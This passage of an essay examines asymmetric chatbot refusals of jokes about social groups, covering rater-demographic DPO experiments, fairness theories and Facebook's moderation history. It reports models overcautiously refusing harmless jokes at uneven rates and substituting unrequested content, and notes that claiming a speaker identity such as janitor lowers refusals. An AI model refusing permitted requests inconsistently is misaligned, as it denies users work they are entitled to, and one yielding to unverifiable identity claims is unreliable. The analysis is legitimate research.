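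GPT-2, Pythia and OPT hardly ever refused until they were trained on the harmlessness data, so pretraining alone can't explain the refusals, at least in the older models. This fits the explanation suggested by Grok's results, that a model's judgments about groups may come from pretraining, while later training teaches it to refuse on the basis of them.

### Models trained on different groups of raters

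Unlike these experiments, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changed who did the rating. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five AI answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile, including a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The researchers generated the answers with a model that had no safety filter, sometimes telling it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

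Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If women had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, men would have about a 45% chance. Men's odds of seeing stereotypical bias were 21% lower. Conservatives and Black participants didn't differ significantly from liberals and White participants on either measure. But the odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% greater for Black participants than for White participants.

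The lack of a political difference in toxicity ratings is surprising, because politics strongly predicted ratings of anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' work. Hostility towards women may divide American liberals and conservatives less than hostility towards Black people does. The sample may also explain the result, since it included Germans and relatively few conservatives.

The researchers then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, with an equal number of ratings from the two groups being compared. They did this with seven language models ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

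| Ratings used for training | Measure | Average difference across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of raters changed what the models wrote even when the rest of the training was the same. The effects were modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. The difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware.

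The significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. Ali and colleagues combined results from seven models, which reduces the influence of any one unusual model but not of unusual raters. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave at most about 690 ratings for each measure. If their views happened to be unusual, all seven models would have learned those views.

The results for emotional awareness were also unexpected, because conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings but models trained on their ratings scored lower. One reason could be that DPO trains a model on which answer a rater prefers, so adding a point to every rating would change nothing. A generous rater may also draw fewer distinctions for the model to learn from. Or GPT-4o-mini's scores may be closer to how White liberals judge emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with those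 scores about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but that doesn't show whether Black or conservative participants would have agreed. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users even though GPT-4o-mini scored it lower.

### Majority votes and disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested ways of handling disagreement among raters, which occurred on about 85% of the answers. They combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on each version, and measured how far toxicity fell compared with the models without this training.

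| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Picked one rater at random | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage could come from having more examples, since there were about three ratings per answer. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per answer, and it worked nearly as well as keeping them all. So majority voting seems to discard useful information. Requiring agreement did worst, but it also left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers for training.

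It is less clear that majority voting did badly because it silenced minorities. With about three raters and a five-point scale, there was often no majority, because two raters who disagree are always tied and three can easily choose three different points. The researchers broke ties at random, so many "majority" ratings were one person's opinion. That may be why majority voting did only slightly better than picking a rater at random. A typical preference comparison has only two options, so an odd number of raters always produces a majority. The loss from majority voting might then be smaller, or it might fall more heavily on a consistent minority.

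These results cover only the overall toxicity of answers, so they don't show whether a model protects one group more than another. A model trained on women's ratings might be less toxic about women, about men or about both equally. The researchers also didn't measure refusals. Developers had built or modified all seven models to refuse as little as possible, but a low toxicity score could still come from either a refusal or a kind answer. A useful next step would be to sort the prompts by whether they attack women or men and count the refusals for each in the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The researchers have published their data and code, so others could try this without recruiting anyone.

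### An experiment on perceived vulnerability

No experiment described here trains otherwise identical models on labels from people who disagree about which groups are vulnerable and counts refusals for each target group. Such an experiment would test the hypothesis much more directly than the existing evidence does.

Researchers would first ask several hundred people how powerful each of about 20 groups is and how easily its members can be harmed. The groups should include some whose vulnerability can't be inferred from their power, such as police officers and senior citizens. Ideally, researchers would ask these questions some weeks before the labelling, so that the questions don't influence the labels. They would then select some people who see a wide gap in vulnerability between marginalised and dominant groups, and some who see a narrow one.

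Both sets of raters would compare the same pairs of answers, each with a joke and a refusal. The jokes would keep the same wording except for the target group. This would give two sets of training data with identical text and different labels, which the Helpful and Harmless experiment lacked. The researchers would take one open model with no safety training, train copies of it on each set, and add two versions as controls.

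| Labels used for training | What the model's refusals would reveal |
|---|---|
| From raters who see a wide gap in vulnerability | Whether these labels produce a group asymmetry |
| From raters who see a narrow gap | How much the asymmetry depends on the raters' beliefs |
| Wide-gap labels, shuffled among the groups for each joke | How much asymmetry remains when the labels favour no group |
| Wide-gap labels, with marginalised and dominant groups swapped | Whether labels can reverse a tendency from pretraining |

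If the labels cause the asymmetry, it should be larger in the first model than in the second, and the fourth should protect dominant groups more. If pretraining causes it, all four models should protect roughly the same groups.

The test should include groups that never appeared in the training data. A model that learned to protect vulnerable groups in general should refuse more jokes about an unfamiliar group that the raters consider vulnerable, while a model that only linked certain names with refusal should not. The test should also include affectionate jokes and ordinary questions about the groups, because a model that links names with refusal might refuse those too.

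The number of test requests matters because the result is a difference between two differences. In an invented example, a model trained on wide-gap labels refuses 80% of jokes about a marginalised group and 55% of jokes about a dominant one, while a model trained on narrow-gap labels refuses 65% and 55%. The asymmetries are 25 and 10 percentage points, so the labels account for 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need to test each model on about 310 separate requests per group. With 80 requests per group, the number Kim and colleagues used in each condition of their audit, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 29 points or more. They would also need to repeat the training several times, because two models trained on the same labels can differ by chance.

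The design still has a weakness, because people who see a wide gap in vulnerability also tend to be more liberal, and some other belief common among liberals might explain their labels. It would help to have a randomly chosen half of the raters write about ways a dominant group can be hurt before they start labelling, as Womick and colleagues had people do for a chief executive. If those raters then prefer refusals of jokes about that group more often than the other raters do, and the model trained on their labels refuses more of those jokes, the experiment would connect the belief to the model's refusals.

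None of this would take much computing time or money. Chehbouni and colleagues' training runs each took about four hours on four graphics processors, so training each of the four versions ten times would take about a week on the same equipment. Ali and colleagues paid their participants roughly $6,000 in total.

A positive result would show that raters' beliefs can produce the asymmetry, but not that they did so in any commercial chatbot, which may have learned mostly from AI-written labels and rules. To find out whether they did, a company would have to remove or replace the human labels on jokes about social groups, retrain its chatbot, and see which refusals changed.

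## Whether a different standard for different groups should be stated openly

A developer that finds its chatbot treats groups differently has to decide separately whether the difference is justified and whether to tell users about it. It could believe that jokes about Muslims do more harm than jokes about Christians, and either say so in its rules or keep quiet. It could also publish refusal rates that it considers indefensible but hasn't yet managed to fix.

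People disagreed about whether different standards for different groups are justified long before chatbots existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* treats it as an open question whether hate speech can target dominant groups, and several arguments from that debate also apply to jokes.

### A rule that depends on power

In 1989 the legal scholar Mari Matsuda proposed that American law punish a narrow class of racist speech. The message would have to claim that a race is inferior, target a historically oppressed group, and be persecutory, hateful and degrading. Hateful remarks by members of an oppressed group about a dominant one would stay legal. Matsuda accepts that such remarks hurt, but argues that they hurt less because they don't help keep anyone in an inferior position, and because members of a dominant group can more easily retreat to places where people respect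 them.

Matsuda also argues for stating the different standard openly. Laws written to avoid mentioning racism, such as bans on speech likely to cause unrest, can end up restricting ordinary political protest. A rule that specifies exactly what it forbids doesn't restrict other speech. It also gives critics something definite to contest, unlike an unwritten habit of raters or models.

Matsuda's proposal would forbid very few jokes, because satire and stereotyping without persecutory language would remain legal. It therefore does not support refusing harmless jokes, as GPT-4o did when a White person joked about a Black person. A company can reasonably refuse more than a state can punish, but a developer who accepts the argument from power still has to choose a threshold, and Matsuda's proposal does not show where to set it.

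The most serious objection is that speakers with little power can still do great harm. In sermons in the 1980s, Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam, called White people devils and snakes. Most Americans did not accept Farrakhan's authority, but the movement's members did. If a follower attacks someone after hearing such a sermon, the injuries are just as serious when the victim belongs to a dominant group.

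Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that some harms depend on a group's position, while the harm of a physical attack mostly doesn't. An insult probably does more damage to someone who hears it every week, and a slur gets some of its force from a history of discrimination. A consistent rule could then adopt the stricter-conditions option from hate speech guidelines, which would leave nearly all jokes about dominant groups unrestricted. The reply still relies on the assumption that jokes do more harm to groups with less power, whereas the experiments on disparagement humour point to greater harm for groups whose acceptance is contested.

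A power rule also needs a list of who is oppressed. Matsuda would decide this from evidence about wealth, mobility, health and survival, and would revise the answer if a group's position changed. That works better for groups at the top and bottom than for those in between. The Ethics Centre's *Punching up* says it is easy to see who is at the top of the ladder, but increasingly hard to work out the order below. Yoder and colleagues had this difficulty when they sorted the targets of hate speech. One researcher did the sorting and ranked only groups on which they expected broad agreement in North America and Europe, putting political groups and many combined identities under "other". A company's list would probably need a similar category, and a rule for how to treat the groups in it.

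### The same answer whichever group is named

A symmetrical rule needs no list. Its usual formal statement is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 for decisions such as who gets a loan. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the decision, A is the person's group and X is whatever else the decision-maker knows about the person. The arrow means setting the group to a or b in a causal model, so that anything the group affects, such as schooling, changes with it. Even so, the probability of each decision must stay the same. A decision-maker can guarantee this by using only information that group membership doesn't influence.

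For jokes, Kim and colleagues use a simpler version, in which changing only a sensitive attribute should not change the model's output. Under either version, a model can't refuse a joke about one group for being more hurtful than the same joke about another, since the extra hurt depends on which group the joke targets. Matsuda thinks a rule should take that extra hurt into account.

Kim and colleagues object to asymmetry in both directions. They argue that giving a speaker more latitude because of their identity portrays their group as weak and undermines its agency, while being more suspicious of a privileged speaker treats identity as evidence of bad intentions. Too many refusals can also erase a group from humour and deprive people of a creative tool. These are good reasons to worry about the speaker effects in the audit, but they apply less to differences between targets. Someone can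 think a joke about poor people is crueller than one about rich people without having a view on who should be allowed to tell it.

One objection to a single standard is that the same words can harm some groups more than others. Calling a Muslim a terrorist, for example, does more harm than calling a Lutheran one. A defender of a single standard can answer that a rule may forbid jokes that revive an old accusation against any group. Such a rule would be worded the same for everyone but would block more jokes about Muslims than about Lutherans, so an audit that swapped the groups would find unequal refusal rates. A developer who promises equal treatment therefore has to say whether it means equal rules or equal refusal rates.

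Kim and colleagues also want models to reason more about context, which is hard to reconcile with their test. The history between two groups is part of a joke's context, so swapping the groups changes that context.

### Judging each joke in context

*Humanistic Ethics of Humor* (Hietalahti, 2024) argues that "punch up, do not kick down" is a well-meant guideline but fails as a universal rule. Punching up can sometimes be wrong and kicking down acceptable, because social hierarchies are complicated and shift. Hietalahti proposes asking whether a joke includes people or shuts them out, and draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation, which means judging a desire by its worth rather than its strength. For example, someone may badly want to humiliate a colleague and still think the wish beneath them. In an article on humour and humanism, Hietalahti rejects fixed universal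 rules and treats the ethics of humour as largely a matter of respecting the other as a full human being.

A Canadian case supports the worry about rules. Authorities in Windsor, Ontario, prosecuted members of the French-speaking minority for publishing a mock anti-French pamphlet meant to show how absurd bigotry is. In some communities people trade racial insults as a kind of play, and even Matsuda would judge such language by the standards of the community that hears it.

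A chatbot often has almost no information about the context. A one-line request may not reveal who will hear the joke, or whether they are friends. When models judged the intent behind jokes, their verdicts changed with the speaker's identity even though the wording stayed the same. A model with no rule may therefore apply an unwritten hierarchy, which would leave a user whose request is refused with no rule to dispute.

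Supporters of this approach could reply that courts also apply vague standards, and make them predictable by publishing decisions and reasons. A developer could likewise publish a few hundred worked examples. A chatbot can also ask the user who the joke is for, which a rater comparing two finished answers can't do. These replies are reasonable, but users may lie about the audience, and published examples can't show how a model treats the millions of requests that nobody reviews.

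### Letting the standard vary

If people disagree about which jokes do harm, a developer could stop looking for one standard. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which software predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a text. Whoever runs the system decides what kinds of people should make up the jury and in what proportions. The software then picks raters who fit and combines their predicted labels. When online community moderators tried it, the juries they chose changed 14% of the decisions.

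The make-up of a jury can greatly affect its verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of Jewish raters and 30% of other raters object to a certain joke about Jews. A jury of 12 with one Jewish member will contain four objectors on average. A jury with six Jewish members will average six objectors, making either verdict equally likely. A developer could require that half of every jury come from the group a joke is about. That rule would be the same for every group, but it would give more protection to groups whose members are more likely to object.

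Another option is to fit the model to each user. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, estimated people's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity from ratings they had given to AI answers on a scale from 0 to 100. For each kind, such as insults or threats, the estimate is an average that gives more weight to answers the user disliked:

sensitivity = sum of (dislike × toxicity score) / sum of dislike

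where dislike = 1 − rating/100

The researchers then tried seven ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a user's profile without retraining it, on 200 prompts. They measured how far each new answer's toxicity scores were from those of the answer the user had liked best. All seven methods reduced this distance, by between 28% and 47%. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt reduced it most, but this method was among the least personal, because much of the reduction came from making answers milder for everyone. Results also differed between demographic groups, and in one case steering made the match worse.

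These profiles record what kind of toxicity a user dislikes but not whom it targets. If one user rates a joke about Jews 10 and an equally toxic joke about men 90, and another user does the opposite, the formula gives them identical profiles. A chatbot that relied on such profiles could not reflect either user's view of who may be mocked.

A better profile would face a moral objection, because the person who asks for a joke usually isn't the person it is about. If each user had a personal standard, the people who object least to disparaging jokes would get them most easily. In the experiments on jokes about Muslims and gay men, the more prejudiced participants were the ones who discriminated more afterwards. The company could set a minimum standard that no user can switch off and let tastes vary above it. That would limit the harm, but the company would still have to decide whether the minimum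 is the same for every group.

### Three requests

Kim and colleagues' audit provides some awkward test cases. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 22% of the time when a janitor joked about a software engineer and 52% of the time when the engineer joked about the janitor. The models also tended to refuse Americans' jokes about Chinese people, and atheists' jokes about Jewish people, more often than the reverse, though the difference between atheists and Jewish people was statistically significant only for Claude and DeepSeek.

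| Request | Power rule | Symmetrical rule | Judgment in context | Chosen panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor about software engineer | Write it, and be stricter in reverse | Same standard in both directions, if jobs count | Write it unless it demeans the engineer | No answer unless the raters' jobs are known |
| American about Chinese person | Stricter in the United States, no clear answer elsewhere | Same standard in both directions | Depends on the joke and who hears it | Depends on which country the raters come from |
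| Atheist about Jewish person | Protect the Jewish person from hateful jokes | Same standard in both directions | Allow teasing about belief, refuse contempt for Jews | Depends on how many raters are Jewish |

Matsuda's definition covers only race, so a developer would have to extend the principle to jobs before it could protect janitors. Janitors seem like the easiest case for a power rule, because they usually earn much less than software engineers. Counterfactual fairness also depends on which attributes someone decides to protect, and discrimination law seldom includes occupation. Even if jobs count, the rule doesn't determine how to close the gap between 22% and 52%. A model would be symmetrical if it refused both kinds of joke at either rate, or if it refused every joke. A model can also protect one group at another's expense. In the audit, the model declined a request for a software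 engineer's joke about a janitor and offered a joke about software engineering instead.

A power rule has to specify a society before it can rank the American and the Chinese person. Chinese Americans are a minority whom US law once barred from citizenship, but an American in Beijing is a foreigner, and the two governments are rivals of comparable strength. A chatbot with users in both countries can't apply one ranking without favouring somebody's point of view. The symmetrical rule works best here. One model wrote a joke by a Chinese person about an American who thinks there are 52 states, including "Confusion" and "Denial". Under the symmetrical rule, it would also have to write an equally mild joke by an American about a Chinese person.

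The atheist's joke causes trouble for all four approaches. People can be Jewish by ethnicity as well as by religion, and some Jews are atheists, so the speaker may be joking about their own group. Swapping the identities is easy in a request but hard in a finished joke, since a joke about keeping kosher has no atheist equivalent. Wealth and employment don't settle the matter for a power rule either. Matsuda points out that Jews who have achieved equality at work still face harassment, and would continue to protect them. Belonging to another unpopular minority would not excuse the atheist, because Matsuda is inclined to prohibit hateful speech by one oppressed group about another. But an ordinary joke about kosher food would be legal under Matsuda's definition of hateful speech, so the chatbot's developer still has no answer for the jokes people are most likely to request.

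### What Facebook changed in 2020

Facebook has applied both symmetrical and asymmetrical standards, and the public learned important details of each from leaked documents. MPR News' *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (2017) carried an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into the company's internal guidelines. Moderators had left up a post by Clay Higgins, a US congressman, that called for killing radicalised Muslims. They removed a post in which the activist Didi Delgado called all White people racist, and disabled Delgado's account for a week. The rules looked symmetrical because they protected traits such as race and sex, but a group lost protection if its description included an unprotected trait such as age. As a result, the rules protected White men but not Black children.

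The Washington Post reported that in 2019 Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts. Of the ten posts that users rated worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and the other three attacked women, Mexicans and White people. White conservatives whom the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed. But according to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech that the company's software removed expressed contempt or disgust for White people and men, or called them inferior.

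This counts against the way Facebook enforced a symmetrical rule, but not clearly against the rule itself. Remarks such as "men are pigs" were frequent, and the software was good at finding them. Facebook did not let it delete many slurs automatically, for fear that it would mistake friendly uses for attacks. Software that gave priority to the most severe posts, whatever their target, would have removed a different mix of posts.

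The researchers proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone. In February 2020 executives rejected most of the plan. They thought it protected too few groups, since the software would no longer have automatically deleted attacks on women or Mexicans. A document prepared for one executive also warned that "conservative partners" might object. The executives agreed only to stop automatically deleting contemptuous remarks about White people, men and Americans.

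Engineers announced the change to a small group of colleagues that October. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) made it public in December in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, and reported that it led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Facebook's written policy still counted the remarks as hate speech, and users could still report them. Only the software treated the groups differently, so the published policy did not reveal the difference.

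Reactions to the policy were divided. Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change had not known about it, but welcomed its attention to power and history. Fox Business headlined its report *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech*. Some Black users told Dwoskin and colleagues that Facebook was removing more of their posts than before. Facebook had hired outside auditors to examine its civil rights record, but did not give them the research into which groups its software was failing. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, told The Washington Post that the company had denied collecting data on the targets of hate speech.

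In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, rewrote its policy. The new text expressly allows claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate about transgender and gay people (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). This is also a special standard for particular groups, but it is published, and it reduces protection for groups that the 2020 project had tried to protect more. Because the wording was public, others could challenge it. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, recommended in its *Multiple Case Decision* that the company identify how the changes might harm people's rights.

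Meta also said in January 2025 that it would use its software mainly for serious violations and generally wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. The 2020 exemption probably matters less now, since a mild insult is unlikely to trigger automatic deletion whichever group it targets. In 2026 Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* described experiments with more advanced AI for catching severe violations, with people still writing the policies.

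### Disclosure and the US order on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. Under the order, suppliers should be able to comply by disclosing information such as system prompts, specifications and test results.

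This seems to require a symmetrical rule, and the order lists discrimination by race or sex among the practices it opposes. But the order makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see, so disclosure also matters. A supplier that deliberately protected marginalised groups more could argue that it complied, but only if it had disclosed this in its published rules. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because a model may have learned the asymmetry from labels or pretraining text without anyone choosing it. A company can less easily use that excuse once it has measured the difference and decided to leave it alone.

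In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order doesn't apply to chatbots sold to the public, though a company might find it simpler to sell everyone the same model.

The case for disclosure holds whether or not an asymmetry is justified. People who think marginalised groups need more protection have an interest in checking which groups a company has included, while those who want the same treatment for all groups need to know that a difference exists before they can object to it. Facebook's civil rights auditors favoured more protection for marginalised groups, and secrecy hurt their work as much as anyone's.

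A published ranking of groups by weakness could insult the groups it protects, and it would attract the kind of political attack that Facebook's executives feared. A company may also be unable to state a rule because it never wrote one. It could still publish audit results showing the share of jokes its model refuses for each pair of groups in each direction. Such an audit would also have exposed the difference in Facebook's software, and it doesn't require the company to rank groups or know where a difference came from.

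Users could also exploit a disclosed rule that depends on who is speaking. In the audit, naming a janitor as the speaker lowered refusals by about 15 percentage points compared with naming no speaker. If a company announced that janitors get more latitude, anyone who wanted a harsher joke could claim to be a janitor, and the chatbot couldn't check. A rule that depends only on the target is harder to get around this way, because changing the target gives the user a different joke.
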